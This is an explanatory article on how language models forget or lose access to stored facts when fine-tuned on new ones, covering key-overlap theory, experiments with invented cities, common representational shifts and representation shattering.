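A language model can also use new facts from its prompt, without any training. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested interference between such facts in 39 models with between 1 billion and 2.5 trillion weights. Each prompt assigned values to 46 categories and kept replacing them, so that "visual art" might be impressionism at first and baroque later. The researchers then asked for either the first value or the latest one. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94 per cent on both questions, but with 300 they averaged 25 per cent on first values and 3 per cent on latest values.

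All 39 models were better overall at recovering first values than latest ones, so the interference was mainly proactive. Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the usual human result, in which new learning interferes more with old learning than the reverse, though they note that the human result depends on the experiment. When the models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56 per cent of the time. Larger models were much better at recovering first values but hardly any better at recovering latest ones. The imbalance was extreme in OpenAI's o1, which ranked first for first values and 35th for latest ones. It was slight in Claude 4.5 Opus, so it doesn't seem unavoidable in transformers.

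Some language models also show a partial fan effect for facts given in the prompt. Anderson measured the effect in people through response times, while *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) measured it in models through probabilities. The researchers gave six models lists of, say, birds and asked whether a certain bird was present or absent. Two models, Mistral and SOLAR, were less confident that a bird was absent if it was a typical one, such as a robin. The other four showed no significant effect. The researchers then gave Mistral and SOLAR sentences like Anderson's, such as "The nurse is in the studio". Both were less confident in rejecting a false pairing of person and place when the person appeared in more of the sentences. The number of sentences about the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect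 in SOLAR. Neither model showed a reliable effect for pairings that were in the list, whereas people slow down for both true and false pairings.

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) found a similar split in GPT-4.1. They paired invented names for objects and locations, and varied how many pairs each name appeared in from 1 to 20. The model recognised 97 per cent of the true pairs when each name appeared in one pair, and 99 per cent when each appeared in 20. Over the same range, the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 17 to 53 per cent. These false pairs recombined names from the list.

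None of this is evidence about interference in the weights, because a model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt. The model computes separate representations for "impressionism" and "baroque", both remain available to its attention heads, and an error means it picked the wrong one. The conflict disappears when the prompt is removed. In fine-tuning, training on "Milan is in Italy" and then on "Milan is in Switzerland" changes the same weights, and the model has no copy of the earlier state to use. The change then affects every later prompt, including those about Turin.

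The direction of interference can also differ. The models in the prompt experiment tended to favour earlier values, while McCloskey and Cohen's network retained what it learned last and lost what it had learned earlier. A model that confuses old and new values in a long prompt might still retain newly trained facts well, and the reverse is also possible.

### From people to fine-tuned models

Small neural networks reproduce both retroactive interference in their weights and the trade-off between faster learning and forgetting. In language models, researchers have tested the role of overlap directly by comparing the keys of different entities.

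Other findings about human memory are still only hypotheses when applied to fine-tuning. People's memory of an old target suffers less when the new target is related to it, which suggests that teaching a model that Milan is in Switzerland would harm the old answer less than teaching it that Milan is in Peru. The plant experiment gives some reason to expect the opposite. The fan effect suggests that training a model on many facts about Milan would make it harder for the model to reject wrong combinations of them, but the studies of the effect put all their new facts in the prompt. If recalling one fact suppresses its competitors, as some psychologists believe, training on answers the model generates itself might harm related facts more than training on the same answers in written text.

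The benefits that people gained over 48 hours have no direct equivalent in language models, because a model's weights do not change between the end of training and the test. Reminding might have an equivalent. Ordinary fine-tuning does not prompt the model to recall its old answer while it learns a new one, but a developer could include both in the training text, for example "Milan, which used to be in Italy, is now in Switzerland". If reminding explains why related material helps people, this wording should preserve more of what the model knew than "Milan is in Switzerland".

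## How an update to one entity reaches similar entities

Training a model on a new country for Milan can change the country it gives for Turin. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of memory to derive a rule for when this happens, and tested the rule's main prediction on language models. According to the rule, the more similar the key of an old fact's subject is to the keys of the newly trained subjects, the greater the risk to that fact.

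### Facts as a sum of products

The simplified model is an associative memory of the kind that Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed. Each subject has a key *k* and each answer has an output vector *u*, both of them lists of *d* numbers. To store a fact, the memory multiplies every number in the answer's vector by every number in the subject's key, which gives a square matrix written *uk*ᵀ. The whole memory is the sum of these matrices:

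$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for subject *x*, such as Italy for Turin. To look Turin up, the network multiplies *W* by Turin's key and compares the result with the output vector of each possible answer *y*. The score of *y* is

$$s_y(\text{Turin}) = u_y^{\top} W k_{\text{Turin}} = \sum_{x} \langle u_y, u_{f(x)} \rangle \, \langle k_x, k_{\text{Turin}} \rangle$$

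The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Turin's entry therefore contributes "Italy" with weight 1. Every other entry contributes its answer, weighted by the inner product of its key with Turin's. Milan's entry adds a lot of "Italy", and Osaka's adds a little "Japan".

Making all of a memory's keys perpendicular would prevent this leakage, but the memory would then hold far fewer facts. Nichani and colleagues note that perpendicular keys limit it to *d* facts, and they prove that random keys, which overlap slightly, raise the limit to roughly *d*². For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit rises from about four thousand facts to several million. The proof assumes that keys are random and that no two subjects share an answer, but many cities share a country, and the keys of Milan and Turin are much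 more alike than random ones.

### What one training step does to an old fact

Suppose the developer now trains on "Milan is in Switzerland". The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is that answer's current probability, minus 1 if the answer is Switzerland. Gradient descent therefore raises Switzerland's score and lowers the others in proportion to how probable they were. In terms of the memory, a step with learning rate *η* makes the change

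$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

where *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. This is again an answer-like vector multiplied by a key, so training has added one more product to the sum. When someone asks about an old subject, the score of any answer *y* has changed by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{old}) = \underbrace{\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle}_{\text{answer term}} \times \underbrace{\langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle}_{\text{key overlap}}$$

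The answer term is the same for every old subject. Only the key overlap determines how much of it reaches Turin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has raised Switzerland's score by 4 relative to Italy's when the question is about Milan. Before training, Italy's score was 2 higher than Switzerland's for both Turin and Lampedusa, an Italian island whose key is less like Milan's than Turin's is.

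| | Turin | Lampedusa |
|---|---|---|
| Key overlap with Milan | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Margin before training | 2 | 2 |
| Push towards Switzerland | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Margin after training | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model's answer | Switzerland | Italy |

With these numbers, the model's answer changes from Italy to Switzerland for any Italian place whose overlap with Milan exceeds 0.5. The answer for Lampedusa is still Italy, but if Italy and Switzerland are the only serious candidates, Italy's probability has dropped from 88 to 69 per cent. A test that only counts right and wrong answers would not detect this drop, though a second shift of the same size would change the answer to Switzerland.

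Editing one fact about an entity sometimes changes a language model's answers about a similar entity. In *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), editing a model to give French as the native language of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky made it give French for Vladimir Bukovsky as well.

In the algebra, Turin's original entry is still in *W* after the update, but a competitor now outscores it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports something similar for facts written into a model one after another. The model later failed every test question about some facts it had learned from repeated statements, yet those facts kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability they had gained when first written. In about the same percentage of failures, the model gave the most recently written fact instead.

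### Many new facts at once

Fine-tuning usually involves thousands of new facts whose answers differ, so their pushes on Turin partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues calculated how much is left. The leftover push varies more as *S* grows, where *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps between Turin's key and the keys of all the new subjects. Their estimate of the chance of forgetting is

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

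where *m* is the old fact's margin and *g* is a function that falls as its input rises. Facts with large margins are safer, and high learning rates are more dangerous. Because *S* is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap, doubling every overlap has the same effect as teaching four times as many facts. The formula rests on an approximation, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions should cause more forgetting than others.

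### Teaching a model 8,000 facts

To measure forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues adapted a method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). They put each question to the model 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capitals of countries and the original languages of artworks. They held out other known facts for testing.

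Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93 per cent in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78 per cent as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning itself.

The decline levelled off once the model had learned the new facts. This follows from the update rule, because as the new answer's probability approaches 1, *ū* approaches that answer's vector, so the change to *W* approaches zero.

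Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost 11 to 12 points. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts that they answered correctly with some prompts but not others. These facts presumably had smaller margins, so the formula predicts larger losses on them. The formula does not explain the small model's results on facts it barely knew, which it never gave as its first choice before training. Accuracy on those facts fell from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent when the training set contained only well-known facts, but fell only to about 14 per cent when the set included new ones.

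The small model lost less accuracy on known facts when the training data was more ordinary. The researchers fine-tuned it on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy rose from 82 to 87 per cent before falling to just under 80, a net loss of less than 3 points.

### Invented cities and random identifiers

The 8,000 new facts were about real places and works, so Kaplan and colleagues could not control how similar those facts were to the held-out ones. In the next experiment, they controlled similarity by making up places and assigning each one a real country at random. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the countries and the training procedure were the same for both groups.

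The model learned all the new facts in every condition, from 1,000 facts to 1,000,000. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points when the model learned about a million places with name-like labels, but by only 0 to 4 points when the labels were random identifiers, however many facts it learned.

The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like place name with tokens from the identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of each kind of name and those of real cities. For each kind of name, they then trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 facts.

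| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities before training | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order was the same in both columns, and the similarities had the same order in every layer after the first few. This is the best evidence that overlap controls the damage, because the researchers could measure the overlap before the damage occurred.

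The researchers also tracked how far the representations of held-out subjects moved during training, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between a subject's representation before and after. In the middle layer, this distance rose to about 5 per cent within the first pass, whichever names the model was learning. It stayed there with random identifiers but rose further, to about 11 per cent, with name-like places. Self-distillation, a remedy that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy, held the distance near 5 per cent when the model trained on name-like places.

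A weakness of the experiment is that low similarity isn't the only difference between the random identifiers and city names. The identifiers all begin with "Loc_", which could let the model handle them separately. The intermediate names make this less of a worry, since the damage rose gradually, but names with more odd tokens may also be easier to keep apart from real ones for reasons that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The experiment also compared four sets of names, not individual cities, so it doesn't show that new names resembling Milan do more damage to Milan than to Osaka.

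### Lack of room, or a habit of guessing

One alternative explanation is that the model runs out of room and has to overwrite old facts to store new ones. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen. They trained language models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on more Spanish with a penalty for changing their existing predictions. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

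Lack of room is unlikely to explain the invented cities, though. Marek and colleagues put the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at least 3 billion bits for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits. Even if the model also had to store all 32 random bits of each identifier, a million facts would need about 40 million bits, or just over 1 per cent of the total. A model that was already full would have to overwrite something even for that, but then random identifiers should have done about as much damage as name-like places. (They may have displaced knowledge that the researchers did not test.)

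Capacity may still matter indirectly. *Knowledge in Superposition* found less overlap between stored facts in larger models, which suggests that a model with more capacity can store facts more separately.

Gekhman and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on sets with different shares of unknown facts and found that it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. The more of them it learned, the worse it did on the test questions. They estimated that learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts would lower accuracy by 8.3 points on the kinds of question in the training set and by 3.0 points on seven other kinds. Learning where one thing is located could therefore lead to errors about who founded another.

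A habit of guessing cannot fully explain the harm, because random identifiers should teach that habit as well as name-like places do. Both train the model to give confident answers about unfamiliar entities. Overlap does not easily explain the 3.0 points either. Making "Greece" more likely should rarely produce a wrong answer to "Who founded this company?", since a country is the wrong type of answer. Some of the harm to other kinds of question may therefore come from a general habit of guessing.

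Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". In the set where half the facts were unknown, long training reduced accuracy from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent with the original answers. With the replacements, it no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. The result fits either explanation, because the replacements discourage guessing and also remove new answers that would compete with old ones.

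Two studies suggest that new facts interfere with stored ones mainly in the feed-forward layers, rather than in the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a model on invented biographies and then on new people. The model's accuracy on the old biographies collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A small network with no attention forgot in much the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, while training only the attention layers caused little forgetting but prevented the model from learning the new facts.

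### Whether the new answer matters

The update rule resembles the simple formula for Osgood's surface. Key overlap corresponds to cue similarity and sets the size of the effect. The answer term corresponds roughly to target similarity, since training the model to give Milan the same answer as Turin would strengthen Turin's answer, and training it to give Milan a different answer would weaken Turin's.

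Kaplan and colleagues tested the effects of entities and answers separately by pairing a million name-like places or random identifiers with three kinds of answer. With name-like places, the model lost 38 points when the answers were real countries, 38 when they were invented country names and 41 when they were random labels. With random identifiers, it lost about 4 points each time. The kind of answer therefore made almost no difference to how much the model forgot. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) supports this conclusion. Its models did 18.5 points worse on a concept when trained on it alongside closely related concepts than alongside the least related ones. About 60 per cent of that gap remained when none of the other concepts shared an answer with it. Sharing answers improved performance by about 2 points, as Osgood would have expected.

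How the new answers are distributed may matter more than what kind they are. Kaplan and colleagues spread their answers evenly over many countries, so the resulting changes to the model could cancel out. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT on 23 kinds of fact, one after another. Its memory of earlier kinds sometimes collapsed and then recovered at the next step. Most of these collapses followed training on facts with very few possible answers, such as which of seven continents a place is on. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced similar collapses by drawing all the new answers from a part of the vocabulary that the old facts did not use.

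A theory based only on similar subjects does not easily explain another of BERT's results. Its recall of official languages fell more after training on native and working languages than after training on occupations and record labels. The subjects were not especially alike, since official languages belong to places and native languages to people, but the answers were all languages and the questions were worded similarly. If the key includes the wording of the question as well as the name, as Palit and colleagues assume, these facts would still have overlapping keys.

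These tests don't cover replacing an answer with a similar one, because the invented cities had no earlier answers. The update rule suggests that a plausible falsehood about Milan would spread to Turin more easily than an absurd one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Italy leads Switzerland by 3 and Peru by 10 for both cities, and that training continues until the new answer leads Italy by 3 for Milan. That takes a push of 6 for Switzerland or 13 for Peru. If the overlap is 0.6, Turin receives a push of 3.6 towards Switzerland, which is enough to change its answer, or 7.8 towards Peru, which is not. In people, however, a new answer usually does less harm when it is related to the old one.

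### Where the account simplifies

The derivation treats all of a model's facts as entries in one linear memory, but real models spread them over many layers. Kaplan and colleagues extended the argument to several memories whose outputs add up, each with its own keys, and found that forgetting should still increase with overlap. In the theory from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), each subject's own vector instead contains its facts in coded form, and the feed-forward layer only decodes them. Such a model could learn something new about Milan by changing Milan's vector, without changing anything it uses to recall facts about Turin.

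Kaplan and colleagues also assume that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers matches the old fact's, but the experiments reused the same countries thousands of times. They argue that this repetition makes the estimated forgetting larger without changing how the conditions rank. They also add up the training steps as if each one started from the original model.

The formula also predicts the wrong amount of forgetting when the measured similarities are used in it directly. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give a value of *S* about 40 times as large as 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but the model lost at most 4 points with the identifiers and 10.3 with the name-like places. Part of the similarity is probably common to almost any text the model reads. In the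 analysis by Palit and colleagues, updates that act through such a common part largely cancel when the new answers are evenly spread, as the countries were.

A nonlinear memory would also help explain the mismatch. In the feed-forward version that Nichani and colleagues studied, an old entry's influence depends on a power of the overlap. If the power is 3, overlaps of 0.7 and 0.3 shrink to 0.34 and 0.03, so a close subject still receives a good deal of influence and a distant one almost none.

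The derivation also assumes that every key stays fixed during training, but the researchers found that the representations of held-out subjects moved by up to 11 per cent. When Turin's key moves, its overlap with every other subject changes too, so overlaps measured before training may become a poorer guide the longer training goes on.

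## What happens to the representations of the other entities

When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented cities, its representations of real cities also moved. The harm depends on how they move. If the representations of Turin, Osaka and every other city move by the same amount in the same direction, they keep their relative positions, and reversing that one movement would restore them all. This simple fix does not work if each city's representation moves differently. Training can also distort the arrangement that places Turin near Milan or one month next to another, and a model may need that arrangement to answer questions it was never trained on.

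### Facts that vanish and come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argued that models often do worse on old tasks after new training because they no longer properly apply knowledge they still have. They called this spurious forgetting. Palit and colleagues produced a case of it that reversed itself.

They trained a small transformer on biographies of 4,000 fictional people, with six facts about each, such as birthplace and employer. They split the possible answers at random into two halves. Answers for the 2,000 people in group A came only from the first half, and answers for the 2,000 in group B came only from the second. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

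Accuracy on group A soon fell from 100 to 12 per cent. It then partly recovered, although the training data included nothing more about group A, and later declined slowly. The collapse had little effect on group B. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on both groups instead declined slowly and steadily.

The same thing happened in a much simpler network, an associative memory in which every fact has a key of the form

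$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here *μ* is a direction common to all the keys, *e* is a random direction specific to the fact, and *α* sets how much of the key is common. In a language model, the common part could come from the wording of the question, since "The hometown of … is" is the same for every person. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two keys is close to *α*.

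The network multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get a representation *h*, rescales it to a fixed length and turns it into scores for the possible answers. As before, a new fact moves an old fact's representation in proportion to their key overlap. Since that overlap is about *α* for every pair, the old fact *a* moves at approximately the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

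where *δ̄* is the average, over all the new facts, of the gradient of the loss with respect to the new fact's representation. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact *a* is, so all the old representations move together. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift.

The average would be close to zero if the new facts required unrelated changes, but in this experiment they all required more probability for the second half of the answers. In the simple network, accuracy on group A fell to 17 per cent, but for 93 per cent of the facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in group A's half. By the same rule, if a developer trained a model on hundreds of invented towns, all in Asia, Asian countries would gain on Italy when the question is about Turin, but Italy would stay ahead of France and Austria.

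### Why the shift reverses

Rescaling to a fixed length, or normalisation, also happens in every transformer. It means that as the common shift grows, everything else in the representation shrinks, including the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Let *s* be the length of the shift and *σ* the length of this individual part. Palit and colleagues showed that, to a good approximation, the shift grows when the following expression is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

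$$\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}}$$

The first *γ* measures how strongly the shift's direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions, and the second measures this for the individual parts.

At first, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so the second *γ* is negative. Shrinking those parts reduces the loss, and the shift grows. The shift soon stops helping directly, because it can move probability to the correct half of the answers but cannot pick out one answer within that half. Meanwhile, the network slowly learns the individual facts. Once their individual parts point to the right answers, the shift obscures correct information, so training reduces the shift. The old facts then recover too, because the same weights shift both old and new representations.

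Without normalisation, the second term disappears, and accuracy on group A never recovered in the simulations. Even with normalisation, recovery is incomplete, because the effect that reverses the shift weakens as the model learns the new facts, and the weights that turn representations into scores keep some of their bias towards the new answers.

The researchers tested this explanation in the transformer by averaging the change in the answer scores over all of group A's facts of the same kind, then subtracting that average. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When they varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but always when the model had learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts. The timing therefore depends on how much the model has learned, not on how many steps it has taken.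 (With only 125 new people, the low point came when the model had learned 89 per cent of the facts about them.)

In a transformer with both attention and feed-forward parts, each contributed about half of the shift. This kind of interference therefore also occurs in attention, although Kaplan and colleagues found most of the forgetting in the feed-forward layers.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

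Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked 422 facts about the real world. The model recalled 87 per cent of the tracked facts before fine-tuning. In one run, the new facts were random employers, cities, countries and languages for invented people. In another, they were the manufacturers of real products that the model did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

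If a common shift was hiding the old facts, it should account for the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix. The researchers subtracted that component, a rank-one matrix like those ROME adds, from all 112 matrices in the model's layers. The component made up only about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical change.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
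|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the strongest component restored most of the old facts but made the model forget some of the new ones. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference to the old facts. Removing the strongest component also had a different effect from going back to an earlier point in training. When the edited model recalled 34 per cent of the new product facts, it recalled 88 per cent of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 73 per cent of the old facts when it had learned equally many new ones.

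With real products, the old facts never recovered on their own. The researchers think this is because a product's name, such as that of a car model, gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and training doesn't undo it. If they are right, the regularities that help a model generalise from new facts can also keep old facts hidden. However, the two sets of new facts differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

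The choice of answers also made a common shift likely. But Kaplan and colleagues used evenly spread answers in their experiments, so the forgetting they found probably came mainly from changes in individual facts.

### The slow drift of individual facts

In the simple network, the specific parts of the keys also overlap slightly, by a different amount for each pair. Each old representation therefore drifts in its own direction as well as moving with the rest. Normalisation does not reverse this drift, which accumulates as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. The drift is also systematic. When the network got a fact from group A wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. The same process can lead a model to place Turin in Milan's new country.

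Countering the common shift does little to reduce the drift. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shift throughout training, there was no collapse, but final accuracy on the old facts was no better, at 45 per cent compared with 51 per cent without the block. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the training data raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17 to 50 per cent, but raised their final accuracy only from 54 to 62 per cent.

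Representations can also drift long after a model's answers have changed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language with several interchangeable ways of expressing each symbol, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only some of them. The models soon stopped producing the others, but when one appeared in a prompt, they still represented it like its synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability took orders of magnitude more training steps to decay.

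Luo and colleagues attribute the decay to random noise in the weight updates, and the effect of the learning rate supports this explanation. After *t* steps in the same direction, the weights have moved a distance proportional to *ηt*, where *η* is the learning rate. After *t* random steps, they have moved only about *η*√*t*. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for steps in the same direction and 1/*η*² for random steps. The researchers found that the change in output followed the 1/*η* pattern and the decay of the representations followed the 1/*η*² pattern, so halving the learning rate would make the change in output take twice as long and the decay four times as long. They found a similar delay in a model that they pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

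Training a model on facts one at a time also seems to interfere with its access to earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts in succession, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the final model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 per cent.

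To test whether the facts had been poorly learned initially, the researchers trained the model on one fact and then on ten more. Accuracy on the first fact was 8 or 9 per cent when the later facts were taught as repeated statements, and between 44 and 48 per cent when they were taught through varied examples. How the first fact had been taught made no clear difference, so the later training caused the damage. Variety may not fully explain the higher accuracy, since repeating one sentence also changed the weights more.

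The failed facts kept most of the log-probability they had gained, and O'Neill and colleagues took this to mean that the model still stored the facts but had lost access to them. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They measured the probability of one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could recover the answers. Some of the gain might also come from the sentence's format, which the later training repeated with other facts.

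General damage may have contributed too. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions fell from 81 to 62 per cent. But with the relevant fact back in the prompt, it still answered 77 per cent of questions that required applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge.

### When an edit distorts the map

Moving every representation by the same vector leaves all the distances between them unchanged. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied what happens when those distances do change. They proposed that related entities lie on a structured surface inside the model, that editing a fact distorts this surface, and that the distortion grows with the distance on it between the old answer and the new one. They call this representation shattering and measure it as

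$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}$$

Each *D* is a table of the pairwise distances between entities, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *R* is zero if the edit leaves every distance unchanged.

In the main experiment, researchers arranged 2,048 invented entities in three unrelated circular orders and trained a two-layer transformer on statements about which entity lies up to four places from another. The model's representations formed rings that matched the circles. It recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen and could also infer facts held back from training.

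The researchers then changed single facts so that an entity's stated neighbour was one to four places away from the true one. The table shows the average effect of an edit to one circle on another circle that it should not have affected. PMET is a newer editing method than ROME.

| Distance from old to new answer | ROME: distortion *R* | ROME: change in accuracy | PMET: distortion *R* | PMET: change in accuracy |
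|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.8 | −2 points | 1.8 | −1 point |
| 2 places | 21.9 | −67 points | 6.1 | −43 points |
| 3 places | 26.5 | −76 points | 5.8 | −44 points |
| 4 places | 28.7 | −78 points | 6.3 | −53 points |

The damage grew with distance, but most of the increase came between one place and two. With PMET, the distortion hardly changed beyond two places. Correcting facts that the model had got wrong also lowered accuracy, by about 22 points on average with ROME. The more a correction distorted the representations, the more accuracy fell, and distortion accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in that fall.

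A move of just two places on a circle of 2,048 probably did so much damage largely because the model was small. Its representations had only 24 dimensions, which left very little room to keep the entities apart.

The effects were milder in pretrained models. Nishi and colleagues made 36 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct's knowledge of the calendar, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the new month was from the true one, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. The ring also deteriorated in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

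The researchers also edited GPT-2 XL to change the country it assigns to each of 25 European cities, including Milan and Turin. Moving Paris to Spain or to the United Kingdom drew the representations of all the cities and countries closer together. The move to the United Kingdom caused more distortion, and the United Kingdom was further than Spain from France in the model's representations. Across the 25 cities, moving a city to the most distant country caused about 15 per cent more distortion than moving it to the nearest. The researchers describe this result as preliminary.

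This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which moving Milan to Switzerland changed Turin's country but moving it to Peru did not, but the two results concern different kinds of harm. Moving Milan to Peru requires a larger change to the weights because the model initially rates Peru far below Italy. That larger change could distort the whole map more, even if Turin's country stays the same.

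### New cities in Atlantis

A model also has to fit entities it has never seen into its existing representations. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities by code numbers and included the answers, but not the coordinates. The model still developed an internal map of the world, and a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to the representations) could recover each city's position from it.

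Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on one kind of question about them. The training data also included 20,000 of the original examples and a small number of examples of every kind of question about the real cities. A model with a unified map should learn where Atlantis is from one kind of question and use that to answer the other six.

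Whether training on one kind of question about Atlantis helped with the others depended on the kind. Training on angles made the model much better at all the others, while training on distances improved only its answers about distances. Park expected a model trained on two kinds of question to do about as well as one trained on the better of the two alone, but models trained on pairs that included distance generally did worse.

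Park fitted a probe to the model's representations of 4,000 real cities and used it to locate the new cities in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the training had included distance questions. The model had learned to answer questions about the new cities without encoding their locations the way it encoded those of real cities. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as accurately as any others, so the errors were not due to where Atlantis is. A model with about four times as many weights also had trouble with distance questions.

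When Park trained a separate model on each kind of question, the distance model's representations were the least similar to the others'. This was an early sign that distance questions would cause trouble. The similarity between two models' representations partly predicted how well learning about Atlantis would carry over from one kind of question to the other, even in a model that had learned all seven kinds together. Park does not claim that low similarity causes the problem, and the mechanism is unknown.

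In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, random identifiers protected the old facts better than realistic names did. The Atlantis result suggests that separating new knowledge from old could have a drawback, because a model that stores a new city apart from the others may be unable to apply what it knows about cities in general. The names can't explain the Atlantis result, since all the cities had the same kind of code number and only the questions differed.

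### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

Most methods for telling whether a model has lost a fact or only lost access to it come from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested several of these methods on models whose contents were known.

Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and a small Qwen3 model the birth cities of invented people. One version of each model kept this knowledge, and another never learned about 48 of the people. In a third, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained the upper ones to stop giving those 48 people's birth cities, which guaranteed that the facts stayed in the lower layers.

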